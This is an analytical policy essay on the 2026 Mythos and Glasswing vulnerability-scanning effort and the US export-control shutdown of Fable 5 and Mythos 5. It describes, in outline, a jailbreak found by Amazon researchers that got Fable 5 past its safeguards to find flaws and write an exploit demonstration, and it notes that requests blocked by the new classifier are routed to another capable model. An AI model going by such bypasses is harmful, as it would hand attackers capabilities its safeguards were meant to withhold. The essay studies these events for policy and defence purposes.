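In May, Anthropic could fairly reply that it was too early to judge. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days its disclosure policy allowed, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But the backlog kept growing. By 2 November the scans had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

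Counts of the fixes differ. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, found 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 629 from Anthropic's own tally. The ledger is probably incomplete, since VulnCheck noticed in September that it listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even the higher count averages only about 20 fixes a week since May, while the scans added about 640 possible flaws a week.

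Anthropic had also put most of its money into finding flaws, the faster step. Its *Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but the credits do not pay for volunteers' time.

A long backlog also poses the risk that CISA warned about with long embargoes. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger and suspects that others are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that others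 will find the same flaws, and that the shorter deadline starts in 2027.

The new limit gives a maintainer enough time to handle one serious report that takes two weeks to fix. A volunteer who gets three such reports at once and handles them in turn needs six weeks, so Anthropic could publish the third flaw before a patch exists.

### What governments did with the warning

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major American banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to know about the risk from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. The Bank of Canada met with Canadian banks three days later.

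Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described Anthropic as "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had worked out what to do. The system card presents the decision as Anthropic's own, based on its tests. Both accounts may be true, but neither shows whether Anthropic would have waited without government interest.

The warning did not give every agency the means to act. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at CISA and CAISI, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. But on 21 April Axios reported that CISA had no access to the model, although some other agencies were using it. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the government had cut CISA's resources over the previous year. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had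 labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Some of the agencies interested in the model also attack foreign networks, and Defense One noted that they stockpile exploits. An agency that wants to use a flaw in an operation has a reason not to tell the software's maker, so an early warning to government may not reach defenders.

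On 15 April two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), cited AISI's tests of Mythos in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, meet the government's basic security standard and sign up for free attack warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. The NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" by updating systems exposed to the internet first, turning on automatic updates and replacing products that no longer receive updates.

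On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury told financial firms to be ready to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers. The FCA says its text is not meant to introduce new expectations, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) read it as a clear signal of how the regulator would apply its existing rules.

This response was proportionate. The recommended measures also protect against ordinary hackers, so a company that followed them would have lost little if the warning had proved wrong. However, the advice was least likely to help the organisations most at risk, many of which had neglected the same precautions for years.

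### Was the alarm exaggerated?

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, adds that some critics compared the announcement with OpenAI's 2019 presentation of GPT-2 as too dangerous for general release. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not check.

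The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to support the sceptics. The model scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, including some of AISI's, yet OpenAI released it with much less alarm and no catastrophe followed.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

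Epoch AI gave two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a stronger one. Several of the tests were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests separated them. The two intervals overlap, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain, but there is good evidence of a jump in exploit writing.

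The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a better model or the large sums that Anthropic and its partners suddenly spent on searching. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that Mythos was not the first model with useful knowledge of such flaws.

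The most informative case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better.

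LeCun and Schneier were therefore partly right about finding flaws, but the stronger case for withholding the model was its ability to write exploits. Improvement in this ability is also more worrying than improvement in finding flaws, because attackers need exploits, while maintainers can often fix a flaw without writing one.

Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic by November, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. This is another reason for doubt, although successful coordinated disclosure would also keep the number of attacks low.

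### What an immediate release would have changed

Nobody can know how many attacks the delay prevented. The uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is evidence against the worst predictions, at least for a model about as capable as the early version of Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence about the stronger version, and some attacks may not have been discovered yet because victims can take months to notice a break-in.

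By 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws Anthropic had found. If Anthropic had released the model that day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws at the same time as Mozilla and Cloudflare. The delay probably helped most with products such as browsers, where one company fixes the code and users receive updates automatically. It helped open-source projects less, since 86% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to their maintainers were still unpatched six weeks later.

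Fortune reported that some security experts and open-source developers argued for releasing the model so that every defender could use it. This is a good argument for companies that can repair their own code, but a weaker one for volunteer projects that already had more reports than they could handle, because more people searching would have added to the backlog. Defenders left out of Glasswing could still use the models already on sale. If Epoch AI is right, their main disadvantage was having more false alarms to sort through.

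### Who got protection first

Anthropic chose the first partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The power, water and healthcare sectors had little representation until June. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the public was relying on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

Anthropic reasoned that fixing widely used software also protects everyone who depends on it. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also required the new partners to meet its security standards, since each additional user made it more likely that someone would get hold of the model and misuse it.

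This is a sensible way to ration access to a dangerous tool. A water utility benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the utility never sees Mythos. But the utility still has to install Microsoft's patch, and it gets no help with software that only it uses. The choice of partners also affected competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had access to the model from the start. Two other security companies, Netskope and Rubrik, had to wait until June, according to sources quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

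Drew Todd reported in October, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals to create three tiers of access.

Anthropic also benefited from its warning, which advertised both the model's ability and the company's caution. AISI's tests and Mozilla's fixes support important parts of the warning, but this benefit is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

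Carlini and colleagues partly met this need by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of documents describing flaws they could not yet reveal. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Attackers learn nothing from the hash, and once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April. But a hash cannot show how serious a flaw is or whether thousands of others exist, so readers still had to trust Anthropic for the largest numbers in the announcement.

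## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

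### From a report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that their report led to the order. The method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Most of what is known about the period between that report and the order comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. It's unclear whether the other companies had found anything themselves. If they were all reacting to Amazon's report, officials had only one independent warning.

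According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, and that President Trump approved the decision. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security. Nobody has established whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

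| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | On record |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about the bypass | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | Unnamed official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
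| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | On record; reporters later saw the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Press report |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 | Letter quoted in the press |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | On record |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | On record |

The two sides disagree most about the morning of 12 June. Officials describe hours of requests, while the source at Anthropic says the company first heard of a national security threat when it received the 1 pm deadline, and was given no details. Both accounts may be honest. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the episode, suggests that officials saw the earlier calls as their attempt at persuasion and set the deadline to force a decision, while Anthropic took the deadline as the first real demand.

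### Why everyone lost access

Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a German engineer working in California as well as a customer in Berlin. It exempted US citizens and permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, switching the models off was the only sure way to comply that evening.

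Checking passports would not have solved the problem quickly, because many people use a model through another company's software, which sends requests on their behalf. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that customers might have to find every internal tool and automated agent that could pass a foreign employee's request to the models.

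The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, so much of the order's added effect fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

### An uncertain legal basis

The government did not publish the directive, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce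 Department had never used that power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick named the people he feared would get the models, but he did not explain what they could do with the models or why a rule about a few countries justified a worldwide restriction.

It's also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers to prompts but never the model's weights or code, and regulators have treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same rules let companies give foreigners in the United States the compiled version of a program, even though a skilled person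 can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible on its face. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law clearly covered remote access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

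### The government's case

The fullest public defence of the order came from David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and co-chair of the president's science and technology council. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks posted his account on 13 June. He said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the safeguards that separated the consumer product from the full hacking ability of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks said they wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

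Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He wrote that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, yet prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety. He disagreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, because he thought anything that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious.

His account is on record but second-hand. He introduced it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government.

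Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, gave the best official testimony on the order a month later. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had no interagency review, which he said the law did not require for such letters.

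If CAISI assessed the bypass before the order, the government has not published the result. CAISI's later findings seem to favour Anthropic. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply-chain label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the court dispute. Hegseth's reaction doesn't show why Lutnick signed the letter.

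### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued on the evening of the order that the bypass unlocked only one kind of behaviour, not the model's hacking abilities in general. The flaws found in the demonstration it had seen were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. The company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would work across a wide range of requests.

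Anthropic had also said at the launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. It aimed to ensure that they were narrow or took substantial resources to develop, and to catch misuse through monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. It did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous release, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process.

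On 30 June the company published a more detailed comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model the company tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Anthropic benefits from this result, but the result is specific, and anyone who has Amazon's report can easily check it. It is also the most important evidence in the dispute, because a bypass of a powerful model's safeguards is dangerous when it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests indicate that this one did not.

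### The outside expert who read the report

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report flaws and who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. She concluded that Fable 5 had done the ordinary defensive work that maintainers need every day, and that the finding should never have led to export controls.

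Anthropic chose her, so she was not a fully independent referee. Her expertise makes her judgement valuable, but a second reader chosen by the government would have made the evidence much stronger.

She also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was wrong, at least for this technique, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time. She was right that the fix would affect defenders, since the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

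That fix may improve security only a little. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that in Anthropic's tests had found the same flaws.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, they argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about what other models can do, not about the bypass.

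Their claim also goes further than Anthropic's. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview supports a real lead in writing exploits. The better argument against the order is that Amazon's bypass did not give access to those abilities.

### The terms of the return

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the less protected model. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use it, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the permission also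 covered their foreign employees. Approving whole organisations avoided the need to check each user's nationality, a difficulty that had made the original order so broad in practice.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, lists three commitments from Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
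- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic, describing its commitments in more detail, said it would give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, supply computing power for government tests, and take part in the new clearinghouse for software flaws. It was already doing some of this work.

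Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can learn it.

Such a scale would have clarified the argument on 12 June. By the proposed criteria, a simple bypass is more serious because more people can use it. Anthropic's officials reportedly stressed that Amazon's bypass was relatively simple, as if that made it less worrying. The bypass counts as minor only if it added little ability, which officials could have tested directly.

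### The limit on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were off, the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company's main rival, OpenAI, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), relying on one unnamed source, called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request when it announced the model on 26 June. About 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

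No reported jailbreak prompted this request. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model's strongest version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete working attack without help. It therefore rated the model below its Critical level. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making the arrangement permanent, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

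CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a White House official who denied that the government had approved anything: "No such permission is required or granted." But when the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements left it unclear whether a developer needed approval.

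The request to OpenAI was still much less disruptive than the order to Anthropic, because testing came before general release and no customer lost a model its business already relied on.

### How good was the warning?

Officials learned something new about Fable 5's safeguards from Amazon's report, but little about AI's hacking ability. They had known since the spring what a Mythos model could do, and Anthropic had told them that narrow jailbreaks would happen. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected.

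Officials had less than a day between Amazon's first reported call and the directive, but they could have used it to test whether a few models already on sale found the same flaws in the same code. Anthropic said it had done such a check by the evening of 12 June. Kessler's testimony does not rule out that CAISI did one too. Six weeks later, however, Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, still could not tell whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

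The order was also a poor match for the warning. Amazon had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order cut off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5 as well. Mythos 5 was designed to have fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's was not new evidence about the risk of letting those defenders use it. Lutnick feared military intelligence services in a few countries, yet his order applied to every foreign national.

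### What the shutdown cost

Defenders lost time because of the order. Glasswing partners on the approved list were without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and others waited longer. For organisations added in June, two weeks was a quarter of the eight weeks they had before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. The loss was smaller if partners could go back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Nobody has published an estimate of how many fixes the shutdown delayed.

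Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to distrust American models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Lawfare reported that a Japanese developer, Sakana, was soon advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Customers who switch to open-weight models for the same reason will be beyond American monitoring.

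The order's most worrying effect on early warning is that it may discourage future reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. A company that finds a bypass in a partner's model now knows that reporting it to officials can take the product off the market within a day. Kessler drew the opposite lesson, that companies that ignore the voluntary process now know his bureau can limit their models. Fear of an order may persuade companies to submit models for testing, but it gives them less reason to voluntarily report problems with models already on sale.

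### The case for stopping first

On the morning of 12 June, officials had good reasons to take Amazon's warning seriously. Amazon was technically capable, had invested billions in Anthropic, and stood to lose if the model failed. Only ten days earlier, Anthropic itself had said that safeguards were not yet strong enough for a general release. Officials could not know within hours whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or the first sign of a much larger one, and anyone could buy Fable 5 in the meantime.

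Officials could also reverse a shutdown, but not the harm from a successful attack on a hospital or power company. Suppose they saw only a 5% chance that the bypass opened up the model's full hacking ability. Stopping the model would still be worthwhile if the resulting attacks would do more than 20 times as much harm as the shutdown. If Sacks is right that officials first asked for a voluntary fix or pause and Anthropic refused, an export control letter was one of the few remaining tools that could work the same day.

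This is a strong argument for pausing Fable 5 over a weekend. It weakens with each day that officials could have checked the report, because the 5% in the example reflects their uncertainty, and a few days of tests could have moved it close to zero or well above 5%. The argument also does not justify taking Mythos 5 away from the partners Anthropic had vetted.

### The case that it was overregulation

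The order could reduce the danger only if it deprived attackers of abilities they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison suggests that it did not, since attackers could get the same results from GPT-5.5 or from Kimi K2.7, which no American order can recall. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they fell below Mythos's level. That would be a good reason to treat the models differently if the bypass had exposed Mythos-level abilities. Without evidence that it had, the government withdrew a heavily protected model over abilities that were also available from models with weaker safeguards.

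The outcome supports the same conclusion. Anthropic brought back the same model after 18 days with one more classifier and a set of promises, some of which the company was already keeping. It could have trained the classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, or during a much shorter pause.

The public evidence therefore supports a brief emergency pause of Fable 5, but not the order that Lutnick issued. He acted within a day of the alarm, and the restriction was wider than Amazon's finding or his own stated fear justified, so it counts as reactive overregulation. Secret evidence could change that judgement. If CAISI had shown that the bypass let Fable 5 combine several flaws into a full attack, even 18 days of restriction might have been reasonable. Sacks spoke of a working cyberweapon, which implies something similar, but no official has published a test that supports it.

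## How to keep government responses in proportion

Long before AI, governments had to respond to alarms about dual-use research and persuade people to report dangers. Their handling of influenza research shows how a restriction can spread beyond the danger that prompted it. Aviation offers a way to get early reports from people who fear punishment.

### The influenza research pauses

In 2011 laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The experiments could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but they could also start a pandemic if an altered virus escaped or someone misused the methods.

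In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, so that governments and scientists could discuss the work. The pause lasted a year. A US advisory board had asked journals to leave the methods out of two papers on such experiments, but it reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared.

The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014. It stopped funding experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. These lapses were a good reason to improve laboratory safety, but none came from the type of experiment the government paused.

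Virologists objected that the pause covered work few people considered dangerous. For example, ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test drugs and vaccines were adapting the virus to infect mice. The pause stopped about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted about half. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

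The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually before funding them. That process was much narrower than the pause and exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance. But it examined only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch complained that the public could not see who had approved those projects or why. President Trump suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" again in May 2025.

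The government set the scope of its pause before it studied the risk, and set no end date. The exemptions limited the damage. Supporters could fairly reply that nobody would have studied the risk without the pause.

The comparison between flu research and AI fails in several ways. The US government could stop most of the flu research by withholding money, but private companies fund frontier AI. Withdrawing a model also takes away a tool that defenders are already using, whereas stopping an experiment delays new knowledge. A restriction on one AI model loses its value within months as other developers catch up, so a three-year pause would make little sense. The closest parallel is between publishing a virus recipe and publishing a model's weights. Nobody can recall either, so a delay is much more useful before publication than after.

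### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had nearly crashed the same way six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a safety reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

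A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong, with their name and telephone number on a separate strip. Analysts read the report and call the sender if something is unclear. They then return the strip as proof of filing and remove anything else that could identify the sender. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and puts reports in a public database.

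The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless they concern a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the person:

- broke the rule by accident;
- was qualified for the job;
- had no violation on record in the previous five years;
- filed the report within ten days.

These limits encourage people to admit mistakes without excusing reckless flying. The FAA can still ground an unsafe aircraft, because the protection covers only the person who reported it.

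AI companies would find that last limit much harder to accept because they fear losing their products, and no government can promise to leave a dangerous product on sale. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take.

Anonymity would also work less well for AI than for aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, direct and repair aircraft, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A report that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks nearly identifies its developer. NASA can publish a report of a confusing instruction from a control tower, but publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Aviation-style reporting therefore suits individual employees and outside researchers better than companies. A company will report early only if it can predict what officials will do with the report.

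### Tools for a proportionate response

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that combines most of the tools for making government responses predictable. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, explains how it would work. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", subject to the limits described below.

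#### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can decide in advance which findings will lead to which actions. Companies then know what to test for, and officials do not have to set a standard in a hurry. Companies can do the same for their own models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August announcement about Astra, applied a Critical level that the company had defined before the tests.

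The FRONTIER Act's trigger is a material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the danger is that the model will help someone develop or release a weapon, including a cyberweapon, that help must also be "not otherwise publicly available". Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have met this condition, because Anthropic found that other public models could do the same things. The condition does not apply to cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

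A fixed trigger can miss a danger nobody foresaw, or one just below the threshold. A model that helped criminals shut down one hospital after another might never put 50 people at risk in a single incident. Anthropic has proposed a bill with similar figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A threshold that high makes sense for emergency shutdowns, but milder measures need lower ones.

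#### Graded responses

If officials can only suspend a model or do nothing, they will sometimes suspend one on weak evidence because doing nothing seems worse. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes a series of steps that Congress would authorise in advance. Officials would first ask for more information, testing, safeguards and monitoring. They could then set conditions on how a company offers the model and, if necessary, later restrict access to computing power.

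An illustrative calculation shows how much a middle option changes the decision. Suppose a model, if it is dangerous, would cause 100 units of harm a day. A filter on risky requests prevents 80% of that harm and costs legitimate users 2 units a day. Suspending the model prevents all of it but costs them 20. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected daily losses are:

- no action: 100*p*
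- filter: 2 + 20*p*
- suspension: 20

| Chance that the model is dangerous | No action | Filter | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 12 | 20 |
| 95% | 95 | 21 | 20 |

Without the filter, officials should suspend the model once they think it at least 20% likely to be dangerous. If the filter is available, they should use it once that probability reaches 2.5% and suspend the model only above 90%. A graded system can therefore let officials act sooner than an all-or-nothing one while suspending fewer harmless models.

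The answer depends heavily on the possible harm and on how well the filter works. Suspension would be best above 9% if the harm were ten times as great, as it might be for a biological weapon, and above 36% if the filter stopped only half of the original harm. Graded responses also take work to prepare, because a developer needs filters and a list of vetted users ready before the alarm. Officials may be tempted to impose the mild measures too often because they seem to impose little burden.

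#### Independent checking

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside body with the expertise to catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

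This is a good way to find technical errors, but the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. Giving NIST or Congress a say in choosing them would help.

The extra step also takes time. In the lead-time example, partners who received a model after the full 30-day review finished their work in week 16, four weeks before the attackers. A two-week assessment would move that to week 18 and cut the lead to two weeks. The assessors could avoid most of this delay by working during the review.

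CAISSI could provide another check, but its independence is in doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Close contact could speed up an urgent warning, but it could also make testers hesitate to contradict a decision the White House had already made.

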